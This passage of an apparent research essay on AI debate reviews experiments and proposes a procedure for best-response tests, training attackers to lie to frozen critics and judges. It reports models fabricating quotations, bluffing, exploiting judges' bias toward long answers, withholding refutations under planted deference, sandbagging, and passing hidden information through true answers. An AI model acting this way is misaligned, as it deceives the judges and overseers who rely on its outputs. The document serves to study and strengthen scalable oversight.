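Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only baseline and training on correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. I put more weight on accuracy staying high, because on tasks with no answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

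The trained critic seems to have blocked the crudest attacks. Late in debate training, the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't show the hacking behavior seen in the baseline. This is evidence that the proposer found no lasting exploit while the critic was adapting to it. A fresh proposer attacking the final critic would have an easier task, because that critic could no longer adapt. Kenton and colleagues don't report such a run.

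### Proposers against a fixed critic

The closest Kenton and colleagues came to this was a set of preliminary runs in which the critic was a fixed model called through an API. These runs did about as badly as the judge-only baseline, or worse, and they conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

This would be expected if a learning proposer can find arguments that a fixed critic can't answer. But the paper mentions the result only in passing, without win rates or transcripts, so the critic may just have been weak. It had not trained for this game, and a critic frozen after thorough debate training might do better.

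Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result by selecting among samples instead of training. For each problem, its researchers sampled 50 solutions from a Claude model and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. They then simulated a stronger proposer by drawing n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If N solutions have ranks from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of choosing the one with rank k is

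(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

They simulated a stronger critic the same way, by favoring the critiques that lowered the proposer's score most.

On a set of coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy, as in Kenton and colleagues' baseline. Adding a critique reversed the loss of accuracy, but a fixed critic did about as well as one optimized by choosing the strongest critique. The main experiments covered only 28 problems in three subjects, and the researchers say they can't yet tell whether optimizing the critic helps.

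The two results may differ because the attackers differ in strength. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the formula gives only an 18% chance of choosing the top one, and selection can't produce an argument that the model didn't already write. Reinforcement learning can train the model to use a rare argument often and to apply a trick from one problem to others. A fixed critic may be good enough against a weak attacker but inadequate against a strong one. Similarly, AlphaZero looked safe from DeepMind's Go attacker until a curriculum improved the attacker.

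### A critic rewarded for the truth

Kenton and colleagues also froze a proposer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers to set its reward. They wanted to know whether the critic could do better, because its reward had leveled off early in the main runs.

In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly saying whether the proposer's answer was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, even on problems it hadn't trained on. In the other version, it earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its message. Progress was slow in this version, and the critic had trouble convincing the judge that an answer was wrong even though it could learn to recognize wrong answers.

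A fresh critic could therefore fail to lower a frozen proposer's reward even if it detects many of the proposer's wrong answers. Suppose it detects 90% of them but persuades the judge about only a third of those. The judge then overturns 30% of the wrong answers, and the proposer looks much sounder than it is.

Kenton and colleagues don't know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. They also point out that a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. If the judge rules only on final answers, a critic that exposes a bad step hasn't proved the answer wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

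This experiment also differs from a true best-response test because the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. A critic rewarded only for winning would have had no reason to defend anything, and might have raised its reward faster by misleading the judge.

### When the critic attacks the judge

The word limits were meant to prevent this. In preliminary runs without them, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They attribute part of the critic's advantage to moving second, since the critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that withstands any attack. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models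 unless something restricts the players.

NashConv might not reveal even a failure this complete. If the critic wins 98% of debates whatever the proposer writes, the proposer gains nothing by switching strategy and the critic can gain at most two percentage points, so NashConv is no more than 0.02.

The word limits reduced the problem but did not remove it. The critic sometimes pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When allowed 150 words, it used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. The limits also prevent the critic from fully explaining some errors, which take more than 150 words.

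Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy with the weakened judge to nearly the level that the normal judge produced with a single critique.

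Instructions did little to restrain either debater. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding lost reward. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. An attacker told to lie may therefore stop lying if telling the truth earns more reward.

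### Whether a dishonest critic matters

Kenton and colleagues argue in their blog post that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because the deployed system would use only the proposer's first answer. The critic's job is to challenge that answer as hard as possible. They still worry about the shouting and bluffing, because a critic that wins with tricks may not learn to find subtle errors.

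An experiment by Wells and colleagues (July 2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, gives this argument some support. The debaters were 30-billion-parameter Qwen models working on competition mathematics, and one of the judges was a much smaller Llama model. In the longer version of the game, the critic spoke before and after the proposer's rebuttal, and it learned to write harsh critiques with little substance. Sometimes it first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The small judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, and its agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps.

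The proposer's accuracy rose anyway, and with the small judge it rose further than when the proposer trained against that judge alone. This is possible because reinforcement learning compares solutions with one another. A judge that accepts 15% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones is terrible, but correct solutions still earn three times as much reward on average.

The evidence is limited because the published curves come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it with a short reasoning limit. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recovering skills it already had. The argument also holds only while the critic's tricks leave some difference between correct and wrong answers. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits,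 accuracy collapsed.

### Comparing nearby checkpoints

A win rate can also hold steady while both debaters improve at the same pace. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues saved copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and had each checkpoint's proposer debate three critics: the one from the same checkpoint, the one from 5% of training earlier, and the one from 5% later.

The results form a grid with proposers as columns and critics as rows. Each row shows whether later proposers do better against the same critic, and each column shows whether later critics do better against the same proposer. Proposers improved until about 40% of the way through training and critics until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles. Accuracy on held-out problems leveled off at about the same point as the proposers did.

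This is useful evidence that learning had stopped, and it is better than looking at the win rate alone. It also counts somewhat against cycling, because in a cycle each new strategy usually beats the opponent from a little earlier. But the grid searches a tiny set of alternatives. Let pₙ and cₙ be the proposer and critic at checkpoint n. The most that the grid can show a proposer gaining against cₙ is

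max over m of V(pₘ, cₙ) − V(pₙ, cₙ)

where m is n itself or one of its two neighbors. A best response takes the maximum over every possible proposer, so the true gain may be much larger.

The neighboring checkpoints also make poor attackers, because they learned from nearly the same debates and probably know nearly the same arguments. In the toy game, if every late checkpoint plays the truth against R1, every cell of the grid is 0.6, but L2 still wins 0.9. Copies of KataGo playing one another wouldn't have revealed the ring attack either. A fresh attacker trains specifically to beat the frozen critic and can keep training after self-play has stabilized, so its failure would be stronger evidence, provided it is known to be a capable learner.

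The grid also records only the judge's votes, so it would look equally stable whether the debaters had settled on honest arguments or on tricks that always fool the judge.

### What an unrestricted attacker finds first

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already produces and the judge already rewards. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) based a prediction on this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. For each known trick, they multiplied how often the untrained policy writes it by how often the judge accepts it. The product, which they call exposure, is the rate at which the trick earns undeserved reward at the start of training.

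Lyu and colleagues tested this on a small model learning mathematics from frozen judges. The tricks were simple, such as answering with a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit a trick, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. In four other runs, they blocked one trick with a rule, and the model exploited another instead.

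For a debate attacker, this favors common tricks over rare, subtle lies. Suppose an attacker writes 256 arguments per training step. In 2% of them it uses an authoritative tone, which fools the judge 60% of the time. In 0.1% it tells a subtle lie that the critic can't refute, which fools the judge 90% of the time. The tone earns about 3.1 rewards per step and the lie about 0.23, so training will probably reinforce the tone first, even though the lie works more often when tried.

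Lyu and colleagues planted the tricks during fine-tuning because the original model produced them too rarely to learn them within 300 steps. Their policies exploited tricks only on hard problems, where a trick was often the only response in its group to earn reward. This is a concern for debate, which is meant for hard problems. In some runs, the policy later switched from its first trick to one that the judge accepted more often, so an attacker that starts with the judge's common weaknesses may eventually find rarer arguments that work more reliably.

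Tricks that fool the judge also carry over from problem to problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their data, models that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practiced. This gap grew much less for models that learned from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across all questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. An attacker therefore gains more on average from a trick that works on every question than from a lie that works on one in a hundred.

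An unrestricted attacker will therefore probably find the judge's weaknesses before it finds gaps in the critic's knowledge. This seems most likely when the attacker plays the critic, because the critic can have the last word. An attacking proposer faces a critic that can point out its tricks, though a frozen critic can't learn to recognize new ones.

One reply is that this doesn't make the test misleading, because a judge that debaters can fool is a real flaw in the system. If a false answer wins, training reinforces it, whether the critic missed a refutation or the judge ignored one. I think this is right about whether to trust the rewards, but it is less helpful for deciding how to improve them, since more critic training won't fix a judge that is swayed by capital letters. The developer has to sort the attacker's wins by cause before deciding what to repair.

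In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws unless something in the training prevents it. This is a harder problem for the test because, if they are right, a strong enough attacker will always beat a frozen critic and judge, and its eventual success will be weak evidence about how well the two were trained. The effort the attack took would be more informative, as with chess programs.

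## A critic trained to catch a frozen liar

The effort an attack takes is hard to interpret unless we know what there was to find. Brown, Kirch and colleagues knew this in advance in their experiment for *Exploration Hacking in AI Debate* (September 2026). They froze a proposer that lied on half of its questions, taught a critic to let some of the lies through, and then trained that critic to catch the lies.

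The experiment was about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids well-rewarded behavior during training. It has the same structure as a best-response test, though it isn't described as one.

### The liar and the critic

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The proposer gave false answers to a random half of them and true answers to the rest. The critic, Llama 3.1 8B, read each response and either agreed or disagreed, which ended the debate.

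To plant a weakness in the critic, Brown and colleagues told the original model to be uncritical of health claims and collected its responses. They then fine-tuned the model on those responses with the instruction removed. The resulting critic deferred to the proposer on health questions without being told to.

They kept only questions that the critic's model answered correctly when asked directly. So when the critic accepted a lie, it was usually on a question its model could reliably answer. The filter isn't perfect, because they asked each question only once, and a model guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

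### Judge strength and the reward table

The main experiments used artificial judges that had access to the correct answers. The judges differed only in their strength c, the chance that they penalized the critic for agreeing with a lie about health.

| Proposer's answer | Critic's verdict | Reward on health questions | Reward on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Agree | 1 | 1 |
| True | Disagree | 0 | 0 |
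| False | Disagree | 1 | 1 |
| False | Agree | 0 with probability c, otherwise 1 | 0 |

A correct verdict always earns 1. Deferring to a health lie earns 1 − c on average, which is less than 1 whenever c is above zero, so the best policy is the same under every judge. Disagreeing with everything fails because it earns nothing on the true answers.

Brown and colleagues tested c at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. They repeated each run with a control critic that started from the original model, without the planted deference.

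They also chose a training algorithm to make the deference easier to remove. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal when every response in a group wrongly defers and earns 0. The algorithm in *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary response with the maximum reward before scoring the group. In a group of eight wrong responses, each then scores about −0.33, and training pushes the critic away from all of them.

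### How long the critic took

After the fine-tuning, the critic caught 8% of lies on health questions it hadn't trained on, compared with 56% for the original model. Even 56% is low for questions the model could answer, so knowing the right answer wasn't enough to make it challenge a wrong one.

With a perfect judge, the control critic leveled off near 90%. The critic with the planted deference improved much more slowly. Its last three evaluations, about 640 steps apart, gave 58%, 64% and 74%, and it was still improving when training ended at 6,380 steps. After about 5,100 steps, it caught health lies only about as well as the original model did before any training.

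These evaluations used only about 54 questions, so the rise from 58% to 74% means about nine more lies caught. The 95% confidence interval for the 74% is roughly 61% to 84%, and it doesn't include variation between training runs. There was also a gap between the two critics in a separate test on 99 questions.

The gap grew steadily as the judge became weaker.

### Why a weak judge slows learning

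Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze how random judging errors affect GRPO. Let p be the chance that the critic defers to a particular lie. In their simplest model,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. J is the probability that the judge rewards a correct response minus the probability that it rewards a wrong one. Here the judge always rewards disagreeing with a lie and rewards deferring with probability 1 − c, so J = 1 − (1 − c) = c. The reward is 0 only when the critic defers and the judge penalizes it, which gives σ = √[cp(1 − cp)].

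The planted critic started at about p = 0.92. The formula then predicts these initial learning speeds:

| Judge strength c | Average reward for deferring to a health lie | Initial speed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

These predictions are rough because the formula describes ordinary GRPO with very large groups, and a real critic won't be equally deferential on every question.

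The formula also shows why the starting weights matter. The factor p²(1 − p)² is small when the critic almost always defers, because it rarely samples the better response during training. With a perfect judge, a critic that starts by catching 8% of lies initially learns about six times more slowly than one that starts at 56%, and it needs about 2.4 times as many steps to reach 90%. At p = 1, the critic never learns. *NGRPO*'s extra penalty should reduce this delay, but it evidently didn't remove it.

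Jang and colleagues, whose planting method Brown and colleagues adapted, found a similar effect in a coding model. Reinforcement learning restored the model after 40 steps of planting but not after 180. Supervised training on good solutions restored both versions within about 100 steps.

In Rad and colleagues' model, a critic with any chance of disagreeing eventually learns to catch the lie if J is positive, so random errors only slow the learning. But a best-response test has a fixed budget, so a critic that learns more slowly ends up with a worse result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that random errors can lower final accuracy when the budget is fixed. It also describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

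### Penalty or noise

Lowering c reduces the average penalty for deferring and also makes the penalty less predictable. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these effects, but they consider the results consistent with the smaller average penalty being the main cause. They didn't test a judge that always gave a reward of exactly 1 − c for deferring, which would have settled the question.

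Noise in the rewards probably slows learning more than the small average difference between them does, because GRPO and *NGRPO* both divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If deferring always earned 0.9 and disagreeing always earned 1, this division would scale up the difference, and the critic would learn almost exactly as it does from a perfect judge. Learning is slower at c = 0.1 because a deferring critic usually gets the full reward of 1. In a group with seven deferrals and one correct disagreement, there is a 48% chance that all eight responses earn 1, in which case the critic learns nothing from the group.

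If noise is the main problem, averaging several independent judgments of each response should recover much of the lost speed. Averaging wouldn't help with a judge that misses the same lies every time.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Real judges may do that. Brown and colleagues also trained critics against two language models acting as judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.3-70B. These critics did slightly worse than critics trained against artificial judges that caught the same share of deferrals.

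They suggest, but didn't test, that this happens because a language model's errors are consistent. An artificial judge with c = 0.5 has a 50% chance of penalizing deferring on each health lie. A language model with the same average might catch the same half of the lies every time and miss the rest. The critic is never penalized for deferring on the missed lies, so it can improve on them only if what it learns from other questions carries over.

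*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) offers some indirect support for this. It measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on different responses to the same mathematics question. At that correlation, eight responses provide about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. But the checker was rule-based, and some of the correlation may reflect how hard each question was.

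*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors in arithmetic training. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker also accepted answers that were only close, almost every response earned a reward by about step 50, and accuracy stalled. This error is more harmful than the one Brown and colleagues suspect, because the model could learn to exploit it on any question. Brown and colleagues say that in unfinished follow-up work, a judge with a fixed set of inputs it never penalizes also delayed the critic's recovery, even without noise.

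### What this suggests about best-response tests

The critic faced an opponent that never changed, and a winning response was almost always within its ability. It also had a perfect judge and an algorithm chosen to help it, yet it still hadn't finished learning after 6,380 steps. A developer who stopped the test early would have concluded that the proposer could get away with most of its health lies, but a better-trained critic of the same size catches about nine in ten.

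With a perfect judge, the developer would at least have seen the reward still rising. A weak judge makes this much harder to notice. If the critic catches a share d of health lies, its average reward on them is

1 − c(1 − d)

At c = 0.1, a critic that catches 8% of the lies earns 0.908, and one that catches 90% earns 0.99. The developer would see a reward that started near its maximum and barely rose, although the critic had learned to catch nearly all the lies. Even a perfect attacker would make the liar's weakness look minor, because the judge gives little reward for correcting a lie.

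The comparison with the control critic also matters for how developers choose an attacker. Both critics had the same architecture, judge and training budget, and differed only in a round of fine-tuning on one topic. An attacker copied from a debater after self-play may have similar habits that nobody planted or knows about. The planted critic also wasn't trained to reason about being evaluated, and a model that deliberately withheld refutations might take even longer.

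In other ways the task was easier than attacking a real debater. The critic only had to give a verdict, whereas Kenton and colleagues' critic struggled to convince the judge even when it recognized a wrong answer. The artificial judges also scored verdicts against the correct answers, so the critic couldn't win by misleading them. The number of steps therefore can't serve as a training budget for a full debate. The experiment also gives little evidence about attacks by a fresh proposer, which has to invent a lie that works instead of recognizing one.

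Brown and colleagues caution that they used small models and simple question-answering tasks, and tested only one kind of planted behavior in each experiment. They also didn't try realistic countermeasures, which might have removed the deference easily.

In a second experiment, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by self-play while instructing it to underperform on health questions. Its accuracy recovered more slowly on those questions than on other topics, especially in longer debates. They think this happened mainly because the instruction stopped improvements on other topics from carrying over to health questions, since the gap disappeared when health questions made up half of the training data.

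## How to design a best-response test for debaters

Brown and colleagues froze a lying model and trained the critic. To find lies that a trained critic would miss, a developer has to instead freeze a critic that has finished debate training and train a new proposer to lie to it. A search found no published run of this test, and the nearest experiments each leave out part of it.

| Experiment | What trains or searches | What stays fixed | What is missing |
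|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Critic | Liar and judge | An attacking proposer |
| Kenton and colleagues, preliminary runs | Proposer | Critic and judge | A critic trained for the game |
| Arcadia Alignment | Proposer, by selecting samples | Prompted critic and judge | Training on either side |
| Guan and Hou | Both debaters | Judges | A frozen opponent |

Other researchers have compared debaters with one another. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, measures a debater's skill by its win rate against other checkpoints. This method can't reveal a lie that would win the debate but that none of the checkpoints tells.

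The procedure below combines methods from the poker, Go and debate experiments. Most of these methods have worked in at least one setting, but nobody has shown that they work together.

### What changes from poker

A debater can write anything, so it has far more moves to choose from than a limit hold'em player, who never has more than three. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, treat every possible response as a separate move, which gives N = 2^n moves for responses of length n, where n can be in the hundreds or thousands. No algorithm can try them all, so they assume access to a best-response oracle, which returns the highest-scoring move against everything the opponent has played so far. They suggest that AI models can serve as this oracle.

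Testing one frozen critic would take a single call to a perfect best-response oracle, and training an attacker approximates that call. Finding an optimal critic by solving the whole game would take far more calls. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, a player whose oracle adds random noise to the payoffs falls short of the best fixed move by an average of about √(ln N / T) per round after T rounds, where N is the number of possible moves. With N = 2^1,000, reducing the shortfall to 0.1 takes about 69,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor.

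Another difference is that the judge can be wrong, so an attacker's win rate reflects both the critic's mistakes and the judge's. Evaluators have to separate the two afterward.

Debaters may also reason privately before they write. This reasoning is hidden information, like an opponent's cards in poker. The poker attackers listed every possible hand, but nobody can list every train of thought a critic might have, so a debate attacker has to learn from the critic's replies.

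Finally, the game value is unknown, so an attacker that wins 78% of its debates has not necessarily found a weakness. The developer can avoid this problem by comparing the attacker's win rate with that of the proposer it replaced, and by comparing the win rate of lies with that of honest answers to the same questions.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the proposer, critic and judge, along with their prompts, word limits and sampling settings.
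2. Collect questions with verified answers. Divide them into a training set, a selection set and a final set, and keep the last two out of all training.
3. Run the frozen proposer against the frozen critic on the final set. Then show the judge the same answers without a critic. Record separately how often true and false answers win.
4. Prepare several attackers with different starting weights, and let each practice against easier critics.
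5. Train each attacker against the frozen critic and judge. In one version, reward it for any win. In another, reward it only for wins with false answers.
6. Use the selection set to choose the strongest attacker of each kind.
7. Run the chosen attackers on the final set. Show them only what an ordinary proposer would see.
8. Sort the wins with false answers by cause.
9. Swap roles, and train fresh critics against the frozen proposer.
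10. Repeat the test on a critic with a planted weakness, to check that the attackers can find one.

The selection set matters because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If five equally good attackers each play a few hundred debates, the highest win rate will overstate how good any of them is. Scoring the top-scoring attacker again on new questions removes this bias.

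### Which debater to freeze

If evaluators can run only one attack and training will continue, it is probably better to freeze the critic and train a fresh proposer, because continued training could reinforce any lie the proposer finds.

The meaning of an attacker's win depends on the debate rules. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), prover-estimator debate guarantees only that every dishonest proposer has some critic that beats it, and the winning critic may depend on the proposer in a complicated way. A newly trained dishonest proposer could therefore beat a frozen critic without contradicting the theory. The developer would still need to know whether the critic can learn to beat that proposer once it resumes training, and how many lies the proposer learns in the meantime.

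*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposes a protocol with a stronger guarantee, in which following the rules honestly and correctly is a dominant strategy for both players. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does, so a well-trained critic shouldn't need to know which liar it will face. If a new liar beats the critic repeatedly, either training failed or the protocol's assumptions don't hold. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, so individual losses are worth examining as well as the average.

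### Starting weights and access

A copy of the trained proposer is the obvious starting point for an attacker because it is already trained on the subject and the format, but it may have the same gaps in strategy that self-play left in the proposer. An earlier checkpoint may use a wider range of strategies, like the early attacker that led Tseng and colleagues to the gift attack in Go. A model from another family is less likely to share the debaters' tendencies.

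Using at least two of these attackers makes sense. If an outside model finds winning lies that an equally or more capable copy of the proposer doesn't, the copy probably inherited a gap from the proposer or is avoiding the lies.

Before training anything, evaluators can look for lies with less compute. Arcadia Alignment's method samples 50 solutions to a problem and keeps those that do best with the judge. But if a winning lie appears in one sample out of a thousand, 50 samples have only a 5% chance of including it. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) improves debating strategies by evolving prompts, without changing weights. Ratings rose quickly in the first five generations, as selection removed the weakest strategies, and steadily in the next ten. The paper doesn't use this method to attack a frozen debater, but a varied set of evolved prompts could give several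 attackers different starting points.

The attacker needs unlimited samples from the frozen critic so that it can try the same lie many times and estimate how often it works. It should also get the judge's probabilities, which show which failed lies came closest to working. The critic's private reasoning could help during training, for example by showing that the critic identified an error but left it out of its critique. The attacker shouldn't see this reasoning during the final debates, however, because its win rate would then no longer be a lower bound on exploitability in the original game, where the reasoning is hidden.

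### Early wins

An attacker that never wins has nothing to learn from. In Go, training the attacker against easier victims first solved this problem. For debaters, the easier opponents could be saved copies of the critic from earlier in training, or the final critic with less time to reason. Weakening the judge instead would be risky, since the attacker might learn tricks early on that work only on the weaker judge.

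Finer-grained scores also help the attacker learn. Suppose a lie has a 2% chance of persuading the judge on each vote. If the reward is the average of eight votes, it will be zero 85% of the time, so it will rarely distinguish this lie from one that never works. Arcadia Alignment instead used the probability that the judge assigned to each verdict, which can distinguish 2% from 1% in a single reading. This required a judge that answered without reasoning first. Such a judge may have different weaknesses from one that reasons, so a developer could use it for early training and then switch to the real judge.

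### Limits and repeated runs

A fresh critic should have the same word limit that the frozen critic had in training. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques and rebuttals but not of the proposer's first solution, so an attacking proposer under the same rules could write at great length or pretend to be the judge, as their baseline proposer did.

One option is to run the attack twice. The first run has only the original game's limits and shows what continued training might reinforce. In the second, a separate model rewrites each solution in plain language and removes comments about the debate before anyone reads it. The second attacker has to win through the content of its argument, so it is more likely to find gaps in the critic's knowledge. Someone should check a sample of the rewrites, since the rewriting model might accidentally correct a lie or weaken a sound argument.

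Malformed messages need their own category. When Guan and Hou ran their debaters without training, the estimator failed to give a valid probability in a few debates. Those debates had no error to average, so the estimator's predictions seemed perfect. If a missing critique counted as a win for the proposer, an attacker could learn to write solutions that make the critic format its reply incorrectly.

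Several runs are better than one long run if training often gets stuck. If each run has a 40% chance of finding a weakness, five independent runs will all miss it only about 8% of the time. However, runs that differ only in their random seeds may not be very independent.

Chen and colleagues' work suggests using noise to add more variety. In their experiment, GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions. The researchers slightly altered the scores the debaters saw after each round and made the debaters' word choice more random. Together, the two changes significantly raised the share of questions the judge answered correctly (p = 0.045, one-sided). This is weak evidence because the sample was small, the researchers tried three variants, and they didn't train any of the models. But giving each run a slightly different reward is an easy way to make attackers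 settle on different lies.

### Questions with known answers

The test needs questions that the judge can't easily answer alone. Otherwise the judge may reject lies without any help, and the result is weak evidence about the critic. The judge shouldn't be too trusting either. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, described an AI judge that believed a lone debater about 90% of the time, and said later work trained a better-calibrated one. If a judge accepts 90% of false answers without a critic and 80% with one, the judge is most of the problem.

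Wrong answer keys are a serious problem because they can cause true answers to be counted as lies. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-generated labels were often wrong, and that its researchers abandoned three datasets for this reason, including the coding benchmark BigCodeBench. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong in a set of 1,000 questions. If an attacker gives the true answer to those 20 questions and wins 80% of those debates, the results will count 16 true answers as successful lies.

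An attacker rewarded only for false answers would make this worse, because it would learn to look for such questions. It might also learn to write a correct answer in a form that the answer checker doesn't recognize, such as 0.5 when the key gives 1/2. A person or a second checker should therefore confirm that each winning answer marked false is actually false.

Brown and colleagues kept only questions that the critic's model could answer directly, and this filter is also useful here. But a test restricted to such questions would miss the lies that worry people most, so the final set should also include questions the critic can't answer.

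### The lie-only best response

A plain best response may tell the truth. For example, against the toy-game critic that chooses between its two rebuttals with a fair coin, the truth wins with probability 0.6 and either lie wins with probability 0.55, so an attacker rewarded for any win will give the true answer. The test will then correctly show that the critic has no exploitability, but it won't measure how well the best lie would have done.

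Kenton and colleagues found similar behavior in real models when they told a proposer to give wrong answers. They estimate that, in a run with a weakened judge and no critic, the proposer learned to ignore the instruction after about a fifth of the training steps.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. In their second experiment, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a model to argue convincingly for a wrong answer to every question. Self-play brought its accuracy back toward the original model's level on topics where its prompt didn't tell it to underperform.

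The solution is to change the reward. Let r be the share of the judge's votes in the attacker's favor. Then

attacker's reward = r if its final answer is false, and 0 if its answer is true

The lie-only best response is the policy that earns the most under this rule:

lie-only win rate against c = max of V(p′, c) over proposers p′ that always give false answers

The attacker should choose its own false answer. If the developer assigns one, the attacker may have to defend an absurd claim when a more plausible lie would have won. Fine-tuning the attacker to lie before reinforcement learning begins is still worthwhile, because a model that always tells the truth would get zero reward on every attempt and never learn.

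The lie-only win rate isn't a measure of exploitability. Against the coin-tossing critic it is 0.55, although that critic is playing optimally. It becomes meaningful when compared with the win rate of honesty:

advantage of lying = lie-only win rate − honest win rate

For the coin-tossing critic, this is 0.55 − 0.6 = −0.05, so training narrowly favors the truth. For the critic that always plays R1, it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so training favors the lie.

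The honest win rate in a real debate should be measured with a proposer that tries its best to be right without seeing the answer key. Suppose such a proposer can solve 40% of a set of hard problems, and wins 90% of debates when its answer is correct and 10% when it makes an honest mistake. Its average win rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. If lies win 55% of the time, lying is the better strategy, even though correct answers win 90% of the time. Debate training could therefore reward lying on the problems where the proposer is weakest, even with a critic that looks sound on easier ones.

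### Sorting the attacker's wins

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 debates on questions with known answers, using an attacker rewarded for any win.

| Outcome | Debates |
|---|---|
| Attacker wins | 780 |
| Wins with a true answer | 540 |
| Wins with a false answer | 240 |
| False-answer wins that a correct rebuttal reverses | 150 |
| False-answer wins that survive a correct rebuttal | 90 |

In self-play, the frozen proposer won only 40 of 1,000 debates with a false answer, so the attacker found many successful lies that training had not revealed. How much lying helped the attacker depends on how often it lied. If it gave 300 false answers, it won with 80% of them (240 wins), compared with 77% of its 700 true answers (540 wins).

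To sort the 240 wins, a person who knows the correct answer, or a strong model with the answer key, writes a rebuttal to each lie. The rebuttal replaces the frozen critic's message and must obey the same word limit. If the rules allow the proposer to reply, the attacker writes a new reply. The judge then votes again.

The judge changes its verdict in 150 of the debates, so these are missed refutations. In the other 90, it accepts the lie even after reading a correct rebuttal, so these are judge failures.

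The division depends on the quality of the rebuttals. A clearer rebuttal might have persuaded the judge in some of the 90 cases, so it is worth trying several before attributing the failure to the judge. Tone and the order of the points can also matter. Arcadia Alignment's critics, which could not reason privately, often raised a few false objections before finding a real flaw, and the researchers note that this would make a judge suspicious of the real one. If a rebuttal works only when it exceeds the word limit, the problem is in the rules, and training the debater or improving the judge is not the obvious remedy.

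The developer also needs to check that the judge responds to the rebuttal's content. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening stance, and that later rebuttals made no difference to the verdict. In their code and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A judge might therefore reverse a verdict only because a critic it trusts disagrees with the answer.

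Two controls would detect this. One replaces the correct rebuttal with a bare statement that the answer is wrong. The other adds confident but false rebuttals to the attacker's 540 winning true answers. If the false rebuttals reverse the verdict on 300 of those answers (56%), and correct rebuttals reverse it on 150 of 240 winning lies (63%), the judge has shown very little ability to recognize a good argument. Running the judge again on the unchanged debates also helps, because some narrow wins will turn into losses by chance.

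The 150 missed refutations can also have different causes. To examine them, the developer can borrow an approach from Arcadia Alignment's sampled game trees and sample 50 critiques of each winning lie from the frozen critic, then check whether any is both valid and persuasive. If one is, the critic could produce the refutation but seldom did, and further training can reinforce it. If none is, the refutation may be too rare or too difficult for the critic, and the developer may need examples written by someone else.

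The 540 wins with true answers could still be harmful. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can win with a correct answer while choosing its claims to pass on information about something else. In the paper's model, each claim is only slightly biased, but the total information passed on can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Sorting wins by whether the answer is true can't detect this.

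### Separating style from content

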